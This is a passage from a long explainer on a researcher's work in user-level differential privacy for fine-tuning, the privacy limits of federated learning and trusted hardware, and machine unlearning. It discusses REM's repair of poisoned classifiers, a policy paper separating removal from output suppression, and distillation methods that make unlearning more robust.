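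Each method could compute the same number of gradients per step, set at 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384. For example sampling, a limit G close to the median number of examples per user worked well. User sampling could use its gradients on more users or on more examples from each. The team's rule was to start with small numbers of both and keep doubling whichever would reduce the noise more. On Stack Overflow with ε = 4, it was best to reach 512 users before taking a second example from anyone. Earlier federated experiments had used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users. Taking 64 from each of 4,096 users gave a lower loss for about the same computation, but reaching that many phones in every round would take a lot of resources.

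User sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every Stack Overflow comparison and better in many CC-News comparisons. Its advantage was largest with strong privacy (a small ε) or a lot of computation. Example sampling was more competitive on CC-News with less computation and weaker privacy, and it gained more when the team assumed more users. Both methods always beat the model without fine-tuning. Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in a later blog post, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, that example sampling did better on CC-News when more privacy was required. This contradicts the paper and is probably a slip.

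The comparison between the methods is more reliable than the ε values. The privacy calculations assume that each example or user enters a batch independently at random, but the team shuffled the data and used batches of fixed size, which can give weaker protection. Charles and colleagues say nobody should report guarantees for sensitive data on this basis. For CC-News, they also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset contains, so the stated ε doesn't apply to the actual dataset.

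*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a later guide to generating synthetic data privately, supports the main finding and reports that user sampling often does better for a given amount of computation. None of the well-known software libraries for private training offered user sampling at the time, and adding it means changing how a training system loads data, forms batches and clips gradients.

User sampling resembles federated learning, but Ganesh and Charles explain that neither method would work on phones as described, because a server can't choose phones at random when many are unavailable. The paper assumes a data centre whose operator already has everyone's text. Its guarantee limits what the finished model can reveal, but doesn't hide the text from the operator. Federated learning without differential privacy limits what the operator collects, but not what the model reveals.

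### How far federated learning protects privacy

The explainer's title is therefore too broad if it refers to federated learning alone, though the article itself explains why more is needed. Several of Mitchell's colleagues, including Kairouz and McMahan, have since made much the same point. They wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy.

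Secure aggregation, for example, protects against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn participants' data. A dishonest operator could add fake participants. If it controlled both Bob and Carol in the masking example, it could subtract their numbers, 5 and 4, from the total of 12 to get Alice's 3. The 2024 review describes defending against such attacks at scale as an open problem.

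Differential privacy also depends on trusting the server when the server adds the noise. By the time of the review, Google had used this approach for more than thirty language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. An ε of 0.994 lets a probability change by a factor of up to about 2.7, and 13.69 by up to about 880,000, so calling a model "differentially private" means little without giving its ε. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far lower. Users had no way to check that the server added the noise. Phones can add noise themselves, but in the Google system that did this, they added too little for a meaningful formal guarantee.

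European law doesn't treat federated learning as a guarantee of anonymity either. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a June 2025 report by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes keeping raw data local as a significant benefit. But locally trained models may still contain personal data, and *AI and federated learning*, a 2026 commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that whether model updates are anonymous has to be assessed case by case.

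Google addresses the problem of trust with special hardware called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields data from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced Google's first use of this approach, for statistics, in March. In October, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) described a system for studying how people use generative AI. Outsiders can verify that the system applies differential privacy to every result it releases.

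By September 2026 Google was also training Gboard models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The programs' code is in a public log, so anyone can check how they add noise.

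In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system performed about as well as the existing one on the main measures of typing. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The new model's privacy budget, measured in zCDP, was about a third of the old one's (0.215 compared with 0.641). With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Part of the gain comes from collecting the data before training starts, which lets the server space out each device's contributions and use them all equally often.

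This changes what "federated" means. The 2022 explainer described training "without any raw data leaving their devices", but in the new system raw training data leave the phone in encrypted form. Users' privacy now depends on the encryption, the hardware and people inspecting the public code, rather than on the data staying on the phone. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters, far fewer than the 350 million in the user-level privacy paper.

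The hardware also has weaknesses. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), all at Google, found that an insider could get around the differential privacy guarantee by watching indirect signs of what a protected program is doing. They fixed one such leak in Google's open-source library and proposed a fix for another, but listed four more as open research problems. In May 2026, Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* introduced another Google project, which combines secure aggregation with trusted hardware to reduce reliance on any one party.

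Even a verified guarantee covers only the unit its designers chose. The new Gboard system limits how often each device takes part, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two units. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference give a user-level ε of 1 for the part of the generative AI study that discovers labels. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which cites the paper Mitchell co-wrote, protects single prompts. A person who writes many prompts would have much weaker protection than the stated ε, for the same reason that ten examples turn an ε of 0.5 into 5.

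## Machine unlearning in an experiment and in a policy argument

Of Mitchell's two papers on machine unlearning, the REM paper offers a way to repair image classifiers that learned from bad data, while the policy paper warns against expecting unlearning to solve the privacy, copyright and safety problems of generative AI. Both conclude that retraining from scratch is often a poor standard, though for different reasons.

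### How REM repairs a classifier

Suppose a company trains an image classifier and later learns that some of the training images had wrong labels, by accident or because an attacker planted them. Schoepf and colleagues use "forget set" for the bad examples the company has found and "retain set" for the rest of the training data. The discovery rate is the share of the bad examples that the company has found. If it has found 100 out of 1,000, the rate is 10%, and the other 900 are still in the retain set.

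Regularity is how much the bad examples have in common. Random labelling mistakes have low regularity because they are unrelated. A poisoning attack has high regularity because the attacker adds the same visual pattern, called a trigger, to many images and gives them all the same wrong label. The model then learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. Swapping the labels of some images between two classes falls in between.

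Retraining without the forget set works if the company has found all the bad images. If it hasn't, the new model learns from the 900 that remain. If the mistakes are random, the damage is mostly limited to those images. But a few poisoned images are enough to teach the model the trigger, so the retrained model also mislabels other images that contain it, including the 100 that the company removed.

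Each earlier method suited only part of this range. Potion, which Schoepf and others published in 2024, uses the same Fisher information as FedFish to look for parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data. This works for a trigger, which a few neurons may encode, but not for random mistakes, which are spread across the network. Example-tied dropout gives each training example some neurons of its own, where the model can store that example's peculiarities, and switches them off after training. This removes random mistakes but not a trigger, which the model stores in shared neurons because it is common to many examples.

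REM, short for "redirection for erasing memory", also uses disposable neurons but adds them after training. It has four steps:

1. Add new neurons with random parameters to the network.
2. Train the original part of the network to stop giving the wrong labels in the forget set. REM does this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler version of running training in reverse. It uses only the forget set here, so undiscovered bad images can't teach the corruption again, but the model gets worse at its normal task.
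3. Repair the model by training it on all the data, including the bad images. Every image passes through the whole original part and a random selection of the new neurons. All images in the forget set share one selection, which becomes a channel for the corruption. REM keeps applying NPO to the original part so that the corruption doesn't settle there again.
4. Remove the new neurons.

Ordinary knowledge mostly stays in the original part of the network during the repair, because it is already stored there and little needs to be learned again elsewhere. Undiscovered bad images are harder to steer because the new neurons selected for them are random and presumably overlap only partly with the channel. Schoepf and colleagues list this on-or-off selection as a limitation and suggest that a softer one might draw more of the undiscovered images together.

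They checked the mechanism on the poisoning task with half of the poisoned images known. At first, the original network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five passes of unlearning, it did so for about 10%, which is chance with ten classes, and the corruption had moved to the new neurons.

### What the REM experiments found

The team corrupted 1,000 training images at a time and tested each of the three kinds of corruption at ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. Most of the tests used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over all these conditions. The combined score multiplies the two accuracies, so a method scores poorly if it fixes the corrupted images but ruins accuracy on everything else.

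| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| NPO on a model trained with example-tied dropout | 77.5 | 87.0 | 67.1 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

REM clearly did best, and it used the same settings for every task. It beat NPO by 17 points, but a company that had used example-tied dropout from the start could have used NPO to come within about six points of REM. On a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, REM scored 73.3, against 65.6 for NPO, 56.4 for retraining and 51.0 for no unlearning.

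Averaging over the ten discovery rates puts retraining at a disadvantage, because nine of them leave some bad images in the data. A company confident it has found every bad image could still retrain, if it can afford to.

When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept NPO running, the score fell only from 73.4 to 69.8, although they call redirection essential. So on average, most of REM's gain over plain NPO seems to come from combining removal with repair, and less from the new neurons.

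The scores also measure only the model's answers. That is the right test for a company that wants its classifier to stop making mistakes, but it doesn't show whether traces of the bad images remain in the parameters, which could matter to someone who has asked a company to delete their data. The team didn't test language models either.

### Removal and suppression in generative AI

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it is fairly clear what it should do after unlearning. A generative model can produce almost anything, and Cooper and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has therefore come to cover two goals, removal and output suppression, that need different methods and may satisfy different laws.

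Developers can remove a web page from the training data and train a new model, but they can't find the page in an existing model's parameters and cut it out. Some methods reduce the retraining needed, but only if the developer prepared for them before the original training. Others adjust the existing parameters, with a mathematical guarantee that the result is similar to a retrained model. Researchers developed nearly all methods of this second kind for classifiers and similar models.

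Most of what people call unlearning in generative AI is output suppression. Developers either train the model further so that it avoids certain content, or leave it unchanged and add filters around it. Cooper and colleagues think these methods are closer to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, than to forgetting.

They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

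- Suppression doesn't replace removal. If a law requires a company to delete someone's data from a model, a filter that hides the data doesn't comply.
- Removal doesn't guarantee suppression. A model trained without a particular phone number can still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about spiders, comics, and red and blue clothing would go much too far.
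- A model is not the same as its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and age, and the model infers their health status from what it learned about similar people.
- Outputs are not the same as their uses. Details of a single chemical reaction may be harmless, unless they are the one thing missing from a user's recipe for a poison.
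- Unlearning can have side effects. Suppressing Spiderman may also block parodies and other superheroes with similar colours.

Because of the second and third mismatches, Cooper and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining. Even perfect retraining controls only what went into the model. In the REM experiments, retraining fails because some of the bad data remains, but for generative AI it can fail even when all of the targeted data is gone.

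### Copyright, privacy and safety

In US copyright law, an output can infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to a protected work. Courts judge this case by case, without a formula, so no filter can apply the test reliably. Removing protected works from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World.

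Cooper and colleagues also reject one use of retraining as evidence in court. An AI company could train a second model without an artist's work, show that it produces the same picture, and argue that the work can't have been the cause. However, copies or imitations of the work may still be in the data, and two models trained on identical data can give different outputs anyway.

Research on unlearning began because of privacy law, and removing data suits that purpose best. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but how it applies to trained models is unsettled. If someone complains that a company used their data without consent, retraining the model without that data might be enough. The company would still have to decide what counts as that person's data, including whether to count a family photograph or a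 picture with the person in the background.

In other cases suppression might be enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. However, a filter may need to keep the information it is meant to hide.

On safety, the disagreement is narrower than the paper suggests. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help people make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Cooper and colleagues quote this as a notable example of such claims, but omit the caveat in the same passage that unlearning often isn't robust and can damage useful knowledge. Both groups therefore agree that current methods are weak, and the remaining question is how much improved methods would help.

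Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods would help enough. A student can work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all of that chemistry from a model would make it much less useful. Users can also supply the removed information in their prompts. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining the harmless knowledge that remains.

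The best reply comes from work on making removal harder to reverse. A few steps of fine-tuning can usually restore what a language model has "unlearned". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that this was true even of a model trained to imitate one that had never been exposed to the unwanted information. The two models behaved alike, but the imitator evidently still had the knowledge, which is good evidence for the third mismatch.

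They had more success when they trained a randomly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but not the hidden capability. Their method, UNDO, adds some random noise to the parameters of a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

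This is progress against people who fine-tune a model to recover what its developer removed. It doesn't help with deciding which knowledge to remove, or with users who supply the missing information themselves. Cooper and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests like WMDP don't check for that second problem.

### The recommendations and Mitchell's own views

The policy paper ends by advising researchers and policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool among several, alongside measures such as licences and acceptable-use policies. It also advises researchers to test a method against a particular law, and to understand that law in detail, before claiming that the method helps anyone comply with it. In many cases, they may find that people actually want suppression.

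Cooper and colleagues also recommend evaluating whole systems, since filters are often an important part of the protection. Relying on filters is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The original developer can't attach a filter to the parameters, so everyone who builds on the model has to add their own.

In their view, judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and not impose huge fines because a model still produces something close to what it was supposed to unlearn. They should also stop expecting models that can do "everything but X", because general-purpose tools such as PCs always allow some harmful uses, while a tool that can't help design a bioweapon, such as a toaster, can't do much else either.

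The advice on reasonable efforts is sensible if perfect compliance is impossible, but it would also suit AI companies. Many of the authors, including Mitchell, worked at Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though many others were at universities and a few at civil society organisations. The advice rests partly on a prediction that unlearning methods are unlikely to improve significantly soon. The prediction remains in the October 2025 version, four months after Lee and Foote's team published UNDO.

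Mitchell is one of 37 people in the NeurIPS listing and not a first author, so the paper shows a position Mitchell signed rather than a personal statement. Mitchell does not appear to have discussed unlearning in any public talk, post or interview, and Mitchell's Google Research profile gives no views on policy. It isn't possible to tell which of the arguments Mitchell contributed or cares about most.

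A note on job changes in the paper lists "NM" as now working at Meta. Niloofar Mireshghallah, the next author listed after Mitchell, has the same initials, so the note is not evidence that Mitchell left Google.

### Untraining and unlearning

In April 2026 Triantafillou and colleagues drew a different distinction, between untraining particular examples and unlearning a whole concept. They define both by comparison with a retrained model. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and S* all the examples of the unwanted behaviour in D. Untraining should give a model like one trained on D without S. Unlearning should give a model like one trained on D without S*, even though the developer has only S to work with.

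Suppose a model has learned to recognise shapes from a dataset with many circles and few stars, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model no longer recognises that star, but it still recognises both circles because it learned about circles from the remaining ones. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

A deletion request from one user normally calls for untraining. If the model never memorised that user's data, it may be right to leave the model unchanged. A model trained with strong enough differential privacy already meets the standard for untraining any single record. Removing dangerous knowledge calls for unlearning, and some common tests don't suit it. A membership inference attack, which tests whether particular examples were in the training data, might find no trace of the forget set even though the model retains all the dangerous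 knowledge.

REM fits this scheme. When the forget set contains all the bad images, S and S* are the same, and so are the two tasks. At lower discovery rates the task is unlearning, and retraining without S is the wrong comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues cite the REM paper as the first to study how regularity affects how well a method generalises beyond the examples it has.

Under the new definition, retraining can still serve as the standard, but only where someone can say what belongs in S*. This was easy in the REM experiments because the researchers had introduced the corruption themselves. For Spiderman, Cooper and colleagues consider the question unanswerable. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't cover every case. A general skill such as detecting edges in images comes from so many different examples that there may be no natural set to leave out.

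Even when the set of data to forget is clear, retraining does not always produce the same model. In *Machine unlearning*, Nachez describes a new test that Google Research presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. Two models retrained on the same data with different batch sizes can differ enough for a standard statistical test to wrongly indicate that unlearning has failed. Mónica Ribero, who also co-wrote the untraining paper, developed the new test with Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton to avoid such false alarms. Only one of the four unlearning methods they examined passed, in simplified conditions, and they have not yet validated the test on large language models.

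### Uptake in policy circles

The policy paper has reached regulators. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held a roundtable for data protection regulators from around the world. In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) summarise the discussion and list four of the paper's five mismatches, without listing side effects separately. Two of the four academic experts at the roundtable were Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, both first authors of the policy paper, so the summary isn't independent support for the paper.

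The experts agreed that developers mostly used suppression filters and that removal was still mainly a research topic. They also doubted that companies would hold deletion requests until the next scheduled retraining, because new base models might become less frequent and removing a lot of data could make those models worse. At least one expert objected to relying on filters because users can get around them, and argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

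In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad turn the paper's warnings into proposals. They treat unlearning as a partial remedy whose strength should depend on the harm. A regulator might order targeted unlearning for a limited violation and deletion of the whole model for a serious one. They suggest that companies handle legally significant deletion requests with the more rigorous methods, which would leave a record for auditors, and use filters for everyday safety. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability.

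The definitions are still under discussion. In July 2026 Nicolas Papernot, another co-author of the policy paper, helped organise the Vector Institute's *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), a two-day workshop in Toronto. Computer scientists, lawyers and a participant from Ontario's privacy regulator attended, and one session was on whether definitions of unlearning match policy. In October Hutson spoke at IAPP's *Learning About Unlearning* (2026), a session for privacy professionals on deletion rights, copyright and court-ordered deletion of models. Mitchell is not on the published list of participants for either event.
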